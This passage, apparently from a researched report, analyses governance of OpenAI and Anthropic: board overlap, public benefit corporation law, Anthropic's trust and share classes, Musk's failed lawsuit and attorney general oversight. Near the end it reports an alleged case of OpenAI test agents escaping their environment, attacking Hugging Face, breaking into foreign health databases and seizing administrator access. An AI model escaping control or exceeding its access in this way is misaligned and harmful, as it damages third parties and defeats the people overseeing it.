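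Many of the shared directors also have a business interest in OpenAI's work. Not For Private Gain counts six with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, two-thirds of the company's board. Taylor, for example, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots using OpenAI's models, so a delay to a new model could affect his business. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent but lets that board decide who qualifies. OpenAI counts everyone except Altman as independent.

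To manage the conflict, the memorandum requires directors who sit on both boards to attend yearly training on their duties to each. The company's chief compliance officer gives the training with outside lawyers, so an officer of the company helps teach the directors when they must put the charity first. The person who signed the memorandum for the charity was also a deputy general counsel at one of OpenAI's operating companies.

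Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, thinks the overlap is a smaller problem than it appears. He told Obsolete that the Foundation's directors owe the mission a duty that the attorneys general can enforce. That duty applies to all 11 directors, whichever other boards they sit on. But Not For Private Gain expresses doubt that even conscientious directors can consistently keep two sets of duties apart. It argues that if most of them were loyal mainly to the company, the Class N stock would chiefly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

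The overlap between the two boards weakens the power to dismiss directors more than it weakens the committee. Dismissing a director requires a majority of the whole Foundation board, whereas the committee's chair has no seat on the company's board, and Christiano is now on the committee.

### Before and after the recapitalization

OpenAI's December 2024 proposal would have left the charity with only the powers of a minority shareholder in a company it no longer controlled. Attorney General Jennings had opened her review in October 2024, and after she and Attorney General Bonta pressed the company, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. The Delaware Department of Justice credits the two attorneys general with the change.

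OpenAI gave few details at first. In a letter to the attorneys general that month, Not For Private Gain (2025) explained why the power to choose a company's directors gives a charity less control than OpenAI's already had. Under the capped-profit structure, the nonprofit managed the business itself, and the operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. A controlling shareholder elects a board and leaves it to run the business. The letter quotes the Delaware Supreme Court's description of shareholders' control as "often latent and indirect in form".

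The letter's best argument is that dismissing directors may achieve little. If the law requires a director to weigh shareholders' interests, her replacement has the same duty and may have to make the same decision. The campaign therefore asked the attorneys general to make the company's certificate require directors to put the mission first in every decision. The attorneys general obtained this only for decisions about safety and security.

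The table compares the three arrangements. It draws on Not For Private Gain's comparison and OpenAI's account of its present structure.

| | Structure from 2019 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who manages the business | The nonprofit, through an intermediary it owns | The company's board | The company's board |
| Charity's power over directors | Full control of management | A minority shareholder's vote | Appoints all directors and can remove them; shareholders can also remove some |
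| Mission and profit | Mission first in all decisions | Balanced at best | Mission only on safety and security; otherwise balanced |
| Power to halt a release | Part of its general control | None | Yes, through the Safety and Security Committee |
| Access to the technology | Part of its general control | None announced | Free, under a contract |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No special right | No special right |
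| Promise to assist a rival close to AGI | In the Charter | Not mentioned | In the Charter, but not in the company's certificate |
| Charity's other work | Few grants | Health care, education and science | Health and AI resilience |

OpenAI says the nonprofit has always governed the business and that the Foundation "continues to control" it. That is accurate if control means choosing the board, but it leaves out that the nonprofit lost the power to manage the business. Not For Private Gain calls the outcome a "significant downgrade" from the earlier structure, though a substantial improvement on the December proposal. Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, is more critical and thinks the final plan "largely defaulted to what OpenAI wanted" from the beginning. His verdict fits the removal of the profit caps better than the governance terms, and he also calls the outcome a relative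 win on governance. Under the December proposal, the charity would have had no veto over a dangerous release and no power to choose directors by itself.

The attorneys general did not restore the nonprofit's separate right to govern AGI. The Foundation has the same powers over an AGI system as over any other model. Not For Private Gain calls this "a poignant loss", because the nonprofit had created its commercial business in 2019 to pay for AGI that the nonprofit would govern. But it accepts that the right might be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plans to list on the stock market. Investors would have been buying shares in a company that might never sell its most valuable product.

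The charity lost the most control over decisions that have little to do with safety. Suppose OpenAI builds AGI, the committee finds it safe, and the company decides to sell it only to a few hundred large corporations at a very high price. This would directly affect whether AGI benefits all of humanity. But it is hardly a safety or security issue, so the directors may take profits into account, and the committee has no veto. Under the 2019 promise, the nonprofit could have made the decision itself. The Foundation could now replace the directors, but their successors would also have to weigh shareholders' interests.

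## What does public benefit status oblige a company to do?

Delaware law requires the directors of every public benefit corporation to weigh shareholders' interests, so any new directors of OpenAI Group PBC would have to do this too. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* also requires directors to consider the public's interest, but leaves them almost free to decide how much it should count.

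### The duty to balance

Under section 362, a PBC's certificate of incorporation must name at least one specific public benefit. A public benefit is any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. It can be artistic, medical, scientific or technological, among other kinds, so a company that makes faster printers could probably qualify. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, names "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" as its benefit, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed in October to list its shares.

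The directors must balance this benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the best interests of everyone materially affected by the company's conduct. For an AI lab, those affected could include its users, the writers whose books it trained on and the workers its products replace. The statute does not rank or weight the three interests.

Section 365 makes this duty hard to breach. A director's decision about the balance satisfies her duties to the company and its shareholders if she was informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares is not by itself a conflict. If she has no conflict, getting the balance wrong does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the certificate says so. This matters because Delaware companies can excuse directors from paying damages for most failures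 that involve neither.

The directors owe the public no duty under this statute. They must consider the interests of a writer whose books the lab used, but she cannot sue them for ignoring those interests. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance competing interests. Under section 367, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of a private PBC's shares. In a listed PBC, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Shareholders of an ordinary Delaware company face no such minimum, according to a law casebook on H2O.

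The difference is enormous for companies of this size. OpenAI Group PBC is still private, and at the $1.25 trillion valuation it was seeking in December 2026, 2% of its shares would be worth $25 billion. Anthropic joined Nasdaq on 19 November. At $74 a share, the middle of the price range Anthropic gave that week, about 27,000 shares would be enough to invoke the balancing duty. A listing will therefore make it much easier for OpenAI's shareholders to bring a claim under that duty, but no easier to win one.

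### Delay the model or meet the target?

Suppose the company that owns Heron, the invented model, is a public benefit corporation, and its certificate commits it to developing AI safely for the public. An investor has promised another $2 billion if revenue reaches $1.2 billion this year. The company can reach that revenue target only by releasing the next version of Heron in October. In September its testers find that the new version sometimes helps users break into other people's computers, and they ask for four months to fix it.

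Real labs accept such conditions. For example, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

If Heron's directors delay, a group with 2% of the shares might sue them for giving up $2 billion over a danger that may never occur. The claim would almost certainly fail. The directors have read the testers' report and the revenue forecast, so they are informed, and none of them would gain personally from the delay. A sensible person could also easily decide that a tool for burglars would hurt the public and lead to lawsuits.

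Now suppose they release the model in October with a filter that blocks the most obvious requests. Another group of shareholders sues, arguing that the board neglected the public benefit. The directors had read the same documents, had no personal stake either, and reasoned that the filter would stop the worst misuse and that the $2 billion would pay for years of safety research. A sensible person could approve of that decision too, so this claim would probably fail as well. A business whose computers Heron helped someone attack could not sue over how the board balanced the competing interests. It might sue for negligence, but it could sue any company on that ground.

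The protection would not apply if the directors had never asked for the testers' report, or if one of them also ran the investor offering the money. It might also not apply if the testers had expected the model to shut down hospitals within days. So carelessness, self-dealing and extreme recklessness can violate the statute, but a considered decision to put revenue first rarely does. OpenAI Group PBC's certificate is stricter than the statute because it bars directors from considering shareholders' financial interests in decisions about safety and security.

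### How a company can drop the status

A company becomes a PBC, or stops being one, by amending its certificate. Its board proposes the amendment, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it.

Delaware used to make it harder for a company to become a PBC or stop being one. When the General Assembly created the form in 2013, it gave shareholders who opposed a conversion into a PBC the right to have a court set a fair price for their shares, and it required a two-thirds vote to drop the status. Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) reproduces the code as it stood that year, with the special voting rules still in place, but Delaware removed them in 2020. More companies may have adopted the form as a result, but the commitment is now weaker because a bare majority can end it unless the company's certificate requires more.

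OpenAI Group PBC has an extra safeguard because it needs the OpenAI Foundation's consent to change its mission. Section 363 of the statute now adds a small one by prohibiting a merger between a PBC and a nonprofit that has no shareholders. The Foundation therefore cannot merge into the company, which would have been the quickest way to put everything the charity owns into shareholders' hands. But the rule covers only mergers, and OpenAI moved its technology out of the charity in 2019 by transferring assets.

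### The case for the form

One argument for the public benefit corporation (PBC) is that it gives directors more freedom to forgo profit. The directors of an ordinary Delaware company can also delay a dangerous model, but they normally have to connect the delay to shareholders' long-term interests, for example by arguing that a scandal would drive customers away. A PBC's directors can openly accept a permanent loss for the public's sake. This freedom helps directors who already want to be careful, but it does little to persuade those who don't. Even companies that want to be careful may hesitate to say so to investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

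A PBC also commits to a public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, which outsiders can read. At least every two years, it must report to shareholders on its objectives, its standards for measuring progress, the facts about that progress and its own assessment. But the board chooses the objectives and standards, so an AI lab could measure its benefit to humanity by the number of people who use its chatbot, a number that would rise with its revenue. The company need not publish the report or hire anyone to check it unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

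A lab would probably choose a PBC over a charity mainly for access to capital. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That is about 600 times what the OpenAI nonprofit received in donations between 2016 and 2020. However, Anthropic could raise that money because it can sell shares, which an ordinary company can also do.

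Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that investors might discount Anthropic's stock because the company is a public benefit corporation (PBC), and considered that status "a bigger deal" than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. The comparison underrates the Foundation, whose powers over OpenAI Group add to that company's own PBC status.

The last argument is that PBC status shields directors from shareholder pressure. Section 365 protects directors who put safety ahead of profit, and section 367 keeps very small shareholders from suing over how directors balance the two. A PBC's board can also resist a takeover more easily. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company selling it for cash usually have to seek the highest price, while a PBC's directors can consider what the buyer would do with the technology.

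But the same provisions protect directors who put profit ahead of safety. And unless someone holds special voting shares, a bidder who buys most of the stock can elect new directors, who can propose dropping the public benefit. Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on special shares to prevent this, which ordinary companies can also issue. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

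### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic was never a charity. Private investors funded it from the start, so it has no charitable assets to protect and no parent charity to pay. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the founders made the company a public benefit corporation and added restrictions of their own because they wanted it to be able to make profits for investors while staying committed to safety.

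The company has five classes of shares. This table combines the terms in the October filing with Lichtenberg's account of it.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
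| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Four seats were filled in October 2026. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and the others are the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, which is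 a fair description of these four.

Under Anthropic's filing, the trust has no authority over the company's daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes the trust as able to stop the company's decisions, but it seems to do so only through the directors it chooses. Before the listing, Anthropic had to notify the trust in advance of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust could then ask its directors to object.

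The trust's directors were not a working majority in early October. The trust could fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of the four had been empty since May, so it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. These details come from *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The filing promises the trust a majority of the *authorized* seats. Because empty seats carry no vote, the trust's power over the board depends on filling its seats promptly.

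### The founders' share

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold the Class F share through a company of their own. The share gives them 50.1% of the vote on general matters, however many new shares Anthropic sells. Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly 10% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of Anthropic and the same majority vote.

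Giving away the money should make the founders less eager for profit. But they will also lose little if they run the company badly, and the other shareholders cannot outvote them. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes follow the split among Class A shareholders.

Anthropic kept this arrangement in its last amendment before the listing, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The amendment, filed on 17 November, mainly added the number of shares for sale and a price range of $70 to $78. Two days later, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* who could say no when the mission and commercial interests conflict.

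On an ordinary reading of Anthropic's share terms, if the chief executive wanted to release a model and the four directors chosen by the trust wanted to delay it, those four could outvote the other three. The founders could not use their 50.1% to dismiss them, because only the Class T share carries votes on those four directors.

### Changing or ending these powers

The founders might then try to change the terms. Before the listing, converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. The LessWrong post inferred that the trust agreement, which was not public at the time, must let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them, presumably through the employees' Class E votes.

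If he is right, the employees would have the deciding say in a serious dispute. They may well be careful people, and their Class E shares pay them nothing, but many also own ordinary Anthropic stock, which a long delay could make less valuable. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in 2023, the staff revolted.

The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days, but the Class T share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after the founders' share is gone. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each elected for three years, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report. A shareholder would therefore need more than one annual election to replace the directors whom the trust does not choose.

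Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its share. If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired it, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions in the certificate. That is some protection, but the new holder could choose a majority of the board, and the provisions leave directors a lot of freedom, as the Heron example shows.

Dropping PBC status altogether would be harder while the trust keeps its share. Delaware's ordinary rule requires the board to propose the amendment, so four directors chosen by the trust could refuse. If they agreed, the founders' 50.1% would be enough to pass it, unless Anthropic's certificate requires a larger majority or a separate vote by the employees.

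### To whom do the directors owe their duties?

| | Anthropic | OpenAI Group PBC | A charity such as the OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors owe duties to | The company and its shareholders | The company and its shareholders | The charity, for the sake of its purpose |
| What they must pursue | A balance of profit, affected people's interests and the stated benefit | The same balance, except that only the mission counts on safety and security | The charitable purpose |
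| Duty to the public under the PBC statute | None | None | The statute does not apply; the attorney general represents the public |
| Who chooses the directors | The trust chooses most, and the founders normally choose the rest | The Foundation; shareholders can remove some | The charity's own rules decide |
| What those who choose gain from a higher share price | Trustees gain nothing; the founders gain through their own shares | The Foundation gains through its stake | A charity has no owners to gain |

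The same statute governs OpenAI and Anthropic, but different bodies have power over their boards. The main advantage of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust over the OpenAI Foundation is that the trust has no financial stake in the share price. A safety delay that lowers OpenAI's value costs the Foundation money, whereas the trust loses nothing if Anthropic's value falls. Anthropic has put roughly 5% of its shares, worth about $63 billion at $74 each, into a Public Benefit Fund, but the fund is separate from the trust and the shares it holds carry no ordinary votes.

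The Foundation has an advantage over Anthropic's trust because charity law binds its directors to the mission even when they choose the company's board. The duties of Anthropic's trustees depend on a trust agreement that Anthropic and its shareholders wrote for themselves. The Foundation also has its safety committee, whereas Anthropic's trust would have to persuade or replace directors to halt a release. The Foundation has free access to its company's models, and Anthropic has announced no similar right for its trust.

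## Who can enforce the mission in court?

Charity law binds the OpenAI Foundation's directors to a mission that covers all of humanity, but very few people can sue them for neglecting it. A court hears a claim only from someone with standing, a recognized right to bring that particular claim. Elon Musk spent more than two years trying to show that a donor has standing. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, and the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises.

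### Attorneys general

An attorney general supervises charities for the public and can sue when directors misuse a charity's assets. Delaware's attorney general has this role because the Foundation is a Delaware corporation, and California's has it because the Foundation keeps its assets and offices there. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, Delaware's attorney general sued over the Kirby foundation's sale of its shares.

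California's attorney general can also ask a court to remove a charity's director. Otherwise, the state's Corporations Code lets only a fellow director or a minimum number of the charity's members do so, as OpenAI (2026) argued when Musk asked for Altman's removal. The attorney general was the plaintiff in both precedents Musk had cited.

A private person can use this authority by becoming a relator, someone the attorney general permits to sue on the state's behalf. Musk applied with Shivon Zilis, his employee and a former OpenAI director. California refused in April 2025, and OpenAI filed the decision with the court the next day in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025) quotes the main reason: "Musk seeks the charitable assets for his own use". A relator normally has no personal stake in the outcome. Reuters' *California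 attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025) reports that the office also did not see how his action would serve the state's public interest. MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025) reports that Musk asked again, and the office answered in June that he had no legal right to a second decision.

### Directors, shareholders and the public

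Until 1964 only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. *Holt*, the case of the osteopathic college, changed this by letting three trustees sue the other 23. According to FindLaw's text of the January 2026 order in Musk's case, the *Holt* justices found no policy against "supplementing the Attorney General's power". They wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits, but they thought the danger came mainly from the general public rather than from trustees, who are few and already responsible for managing the charity.

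If the Foundation's board voted nine to two to give up its Class N stock, and with it the power to appoint the company's directors, either dissenter could ask a court under *Holt* to stop the other nine. This makes Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two directors who do not sit on the company's board, more important than their votes alone would. If the other nine sued, they would be challenging decisions they may also have made as directors of the company. According to OpenAI's October 2025 motion for summary judgment, only current directors can start such a case, so a director who resigns in protest loses that right.

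Shareholders of OpenAI Group PBC can sue over how its directors balance profit against the public benefit, but not over the charity's purpose. The Foundation is a shareholder and owns far more than the 2% required to sue, so it could sue the company's directors, although the same nine people would be on both sides of the case.

The public can only ask the attorney general to act. Nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general in April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, and OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petitioners had serious misconceptions. The attorney general did not have to rule on the petition, whereas a judge would have to rule on a lawsuit. Anyone else who wants to sue must show a "special interest" in the charity. A patient might have one in the only hospital in town, but it is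 hard to see who has a special interest in a mission meant to benefit everyone.

### Musk's claims

Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He withdrew that case in June, the day before a hearing on whether it should go ahead, and sued again in federal court in August. By November his federal complaint contained 26 claims. He also asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to block OpenAI's first restructuring plan while the case continued.

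She refused in March 2025. Musk mainly argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which OpenAI broke by becoming a closed, commercial business. The judge called the existence of such a trust "a toss-up". In May she used the same phrase about whether OpenAI's leaders had made him any legally binding promises, but she let his fraud claim continue.

Most of the other claims disappeared before the trial. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk dropped fraud three days before jury selection.

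| Claim | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Half of the original 26, including breach of contract, self-dealing and racketeering | The judge dismissed them on OpenAI's early motions |
| Implied contract with OpenAI | Musk dropped it in October 2025 |
| Interference with contract and unjust enrichment, against Microsoft | The judge ended both in January 2026 |
| Fraud and constructive fraud, against OpenAI and its leaders | Musk dropped both in April 2026 |
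| Breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, against OpenAI and its leaders | Went to trial; too late |
| Aiding and abetting a breach of duty, against Microsoft | Went to trial; too late |
| Antitrust and unfair competition | Left for a possible second phase |

Three of the dismissed claims were derivative, meaning Musk brought them on behalf of the OpenAI nonprofit and any money recovered would have gone to it. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that he had no standing to sue on the charity's behalf. He could sue only as a donor, over a trust that his own gifts had created.

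### Can a donor sue?

Under the traditional American rule, donors cannot sue over money they have given to a charity. The exception is a donor who keeps a reversionary interest, which is a right to get the property back if the charity breaks the terms of the gift. Musk acknowledged in court that he had no such right.

Gonzalez Rogers nevertheless let him sue. Her order of 15 January 2026 relies on the Restatements of Trusts, summaries of American law that judges often follow although they are not statutes. The second Restatement, from 1959, barred the person who created a charitable trust from suing to enforce it unless he had a special interest, but a 2012 passage in the third allows him to sue. California's courts had adopted the older text but have since relied on the newer one for guidance, so she applied the newer rule.

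She also relied on a California case from 2005, *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*. A donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery on the condition that its holder do basic research. If the university did not comply, the money would go to another medical school. The donor claimed the university had never appointed a qualified person, and the court let the donor sue.

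OpenAI's lawyers read *L.B. Research* as an ordinary reversion case, because the contract took the money away from a university that broke the terms. Gonzalez Rogers answered that the money would have gone to another school, not back to the donor. She is right about the contract, but two other federal trial judges in California have read the case as OpenAI does. OpenAI also quoted a 2005 survey by the law professor Iris Goodwin, who found that nearly all modern American authorities refuse standing to donors without a reversionary interest. The January order therefore helps donors but gives them weak protection, because it is one trial judge's interpretation of state law and other judges need not follow it.

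Musk's money had also reached OpenAI through intermediaries. He gave some of it to YC.org, a charity that collected donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. Most of the rest went through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes a tax deduction immediately and later recommends which charities should get the money. The fund owns the money in the meantime and may ignore the recommendation.

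OpenAI argued that Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org had therefore made the gifts, and that no court had ever let a donor sue a charity over money from such an intermediary. It relied mainly on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), in which a federal appeals court held that a donor had no standing to sue over the fees on his fund.

Gonzalez Rogers distinguished that case because Pinkert had sued the fund itself over fees, which he had no right to advise on, while Musk was suing the charity that received the money. Musk had used his right to recommend, and nobody could name an occasion when an intermediary had refused him. She added that a ruling for OpenAI would make a large share of charitable trusts much harder to enforce. This practical argument is persuasive, but OpenAI's objection also has some merit, since Musk took a tax deduction for giving up control of the money and then claimed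 a right to enforce the terms of the gift.

A donor who wrote a cheque directly to a charity and stated a condition in the covering letter would have a better case than Musk had, because the same objection about control would not apply.

### The evidence

Musk's best documentary evidence dates from late 2017, when the founders were arguing about how to pay for AGI. In September he told the others either to leave and start something else or to continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they committed. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Greg Brockman sent a similar assurance through Zilis.

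Brockman's private notes from that November suggest other plans. He wrote that the founders "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they created a commercial company three months later "then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be wrong to steal the nonprofit from Musk. The notes could mean that Brockman was planning to deceive a donor, or that he was trying to avoid making a promise he might break. The first reading is harder to dismiss because he had already reassured Musk.

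But the notes are stronger evidence of fraud than of a broken trust, and Musk dropped his fraud claims before the trial. A charitable trust depends on the terms set when the donor makes the gift. Musk had stopped his quarterly payments of $5 million in August 2017, before the assurances, and afterwards gave just under $10 million for office rent.

OpenAI could show that its tax filings and audited accounts reported no gifts with special restrictions, and that Musk had access to them and did not object. Musk had also proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, as its "cash cow", so he was not against commercial money in itself. Musk replied that he had always insisted on keeping OpenAI a philanthropic project.

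Witnesses at the trial also called Altman dishonest (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Their testimony may matter a great deal to someone deciding whether he should run an AI lab, but it does little to establish the terms of a gift made in 2016.

### What Musk asked for

In January 2026 the only remedy Musk asked for was that the OpenAI nonprofit pay him more than $100 billion. The charity would have paid for a wrong that, by his own account, others had done to it. His expert, Paul Wazzan, multiplied the value of the for-profit business by the nonprofit's share of it, then by the fraction of that stake he attributed to Musk's contributions. For example, if the stake were worth $130 billion and Wazzan attributed half of it to Musk, the formula would give Musk $65 billion.

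On 7 April, three weeks before the trial, he replaced this with a plan to return all improper gains to the charity. He also asked the judge to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, undo the October 2025 recapitalization, and supervise OpenAI's future product releases, fundraising and corporate transactions.

Press reports give different totals, partly because the new plan did not include a sum. The Decoder (2026) put the lawsuit at $134 billion, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) put it at $150 billion, and SiliconANGLE (2026), citing CNBC, put it at up to $180 billion. Some of these figures include Microsoft's gains, which may partly explain why they exceed the $100 billion that Musk sought from the nonprofit. None of these sums was close to being awarded. According to the website devtake, Gonzalez Rogers told one of Musk's experts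 that his analysis seemed "devoid of connection to the underlying facts".

OpenAI objected that the new plan left Musk without standing. If the money went to the charity, he was suing on its behalf, which the judge had already said he could not do. If the money went to him, he was taking charitable assets for himself, which was why California had refused to make him a relator. By this argument, a donor could never recover anything for the charity.

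That would make donor standing almost useless, and *L.B. Research* suggests that it goes too far, because the donor there could sue even though the money would only go to a medical school. OpenAI had a better argument about timing, since Musk changed his plan after both sides had gathered evidence and prepared for a different case.

OpenAI also had a strong objection to court supervision. Labs release models every few months or faster, and a judge would have had to decide whether each release fit a mission to benefit all of humanity. OpenAI argued that this would displace the California and Delaware attorneys general, who were already supervising it.

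### The verdict of May 2026

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April with a nine-person advisory jury, which left the decision to the judge. On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims that day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

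A plaintiff usually has to file a claim of this kind within a fixed time after they discovered the wrong, or should have discovered it. Devtake lists the cut-off dates as 5 August 2021, 14 November 2021 and 5 August 2022. These dates match the three-year and two-year periods in the January order, counted back from Musk's first federal complaint and, presumably for Microsoft, from his amended one.

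Musk said he had learned the truth only in 2023, when OpenAI announced Microsoft's $10 billion investment. His claim had some merit. Altman had sent him the terms of the capped-profit company in 2018 and a draft announcement in 2019, but the judge had seen no evidence that anyone told him the size of the profit cap or told him that nearly all the nonprofit's technology had moved to the company. But in September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". If he believed that, he had good reason to investigate, and nearly a year to do so before the first cut-off date.

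Time limits make it especially hard to challenge a charity that changes gradually. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have answered that the nonprofit still controlled everything. He sued after the business had become very valuable, and by then the 2019 transfer was too old to challenge. The October 2025 recapitalization was recent enough, but he did not try to block the final version before it closed. Musk's own expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, testified that he was concerned with earlier restructurings.

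The verdict left the main questions open, as Michigan Public (2026) pointed out. The court did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI's leaders broke it, or whether they enriched themselves unfairly. The finding concerns what Musk knew and when, so it does not prevent an attorney general from suing.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that his lawyers were preparing the appeal on 26 May, along with a possible second phase of the trial on his antitrust claims. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle to win the appeal, because when he knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn factual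 findings. Even if he won, the likely result would be another trial, since there is no ruling on the trust itself to reverse.

### What the attorneys general can do now

The memorandum of understanding gives California's attorney general rights that he would not have over an ordinary charity, including the 21 days' notice of a change of control. The notice matters because courts are much more willing to stop a transaction than to undo one. In April 2026 OpenAI argued that reversing the recapitalization, then less than six months old, would disrupt everyone who had made plans around it. Three weeks is enough to ask a judge for a temporary order, but not to investigate a complicated sale from the beginning. The memorandum therefore also provides for meetings between OpenAI and the attorney general's office, which should give his staff some knowledge of the company before a notice arrives.

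It settles in advance which court will hear a dispute, and it reserves the attorney general's rights, so he can still sue under charity law even though he did not object in 2025. If the Foundation gave up its Class N stock without telling him, for example, he could sue over the missing notice, which would be easy to prove, or argue that the decision itself betrayed the mission, which would be harder to prove but could justify a stronger remedy.

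The memorandum does not give the attorney general a veto. If he receives notice of a sale and objects, he still has to persuade a judge to stop it. Outsiders such as the Not For Private Gain campaign are not parties to the memorandum, so if they think OpenAI has broken it, they will normally have to persuade him to act first.

Delaware's attorney general is also watching OpenAI, so oversight could continue if one official lost interest. But each might leave the work to the other.

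### California's complaint of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-source AI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked the site for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

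Bonta alleges in the complaint that other OpenAI agents broke into foreign government databases of health information and gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI reportedly admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

The complaint's first page cites California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and a statute on public nuisances, which are harms to the community at large. Neither is a charity law, and Bonta could have used both against a company with no charitable history. He writes that AI developers must act safely "like any business".

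He had good practical reasons to leave charity law out, so the omission doesn't mean he thinks OpenAI is fulfilling its mission. He has to prove that OpenAI's testing endangers the public to show a nuisance. For a breach of charitable duty, he would also have to prove what the Foundation's directors knew and should have done, and persuade a judge that poor security violates a purpose about AGI benefiting humanity. Unfair competition law also offers civil penalties. Since the memorandum reserves his rights, he can bring a charity claim later if the evidence supports one.

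Bonta's choice suggests that the mission is not yet a convenient way to enforce safety. He told OpenAI's board that its mission required safe deployment, but a year later he used general business law to respond to an alleged loss of control over dangerous models. If he wins, the court may order better safeguards without deciding what the mission requires.

Bonta has sued the Foundation as well as the company, which puts him in an odd position. His office protects the Foundation's assets for the public, and any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of those assets. But the Foundation's safety committee has power over the company's models, so he may want a court order that binds the Foundation too.

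Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If this is true, the memorandum may not work well, because it depends on OpenAI giving his office the information the office needs.

### Public officials or private plaintiffs?

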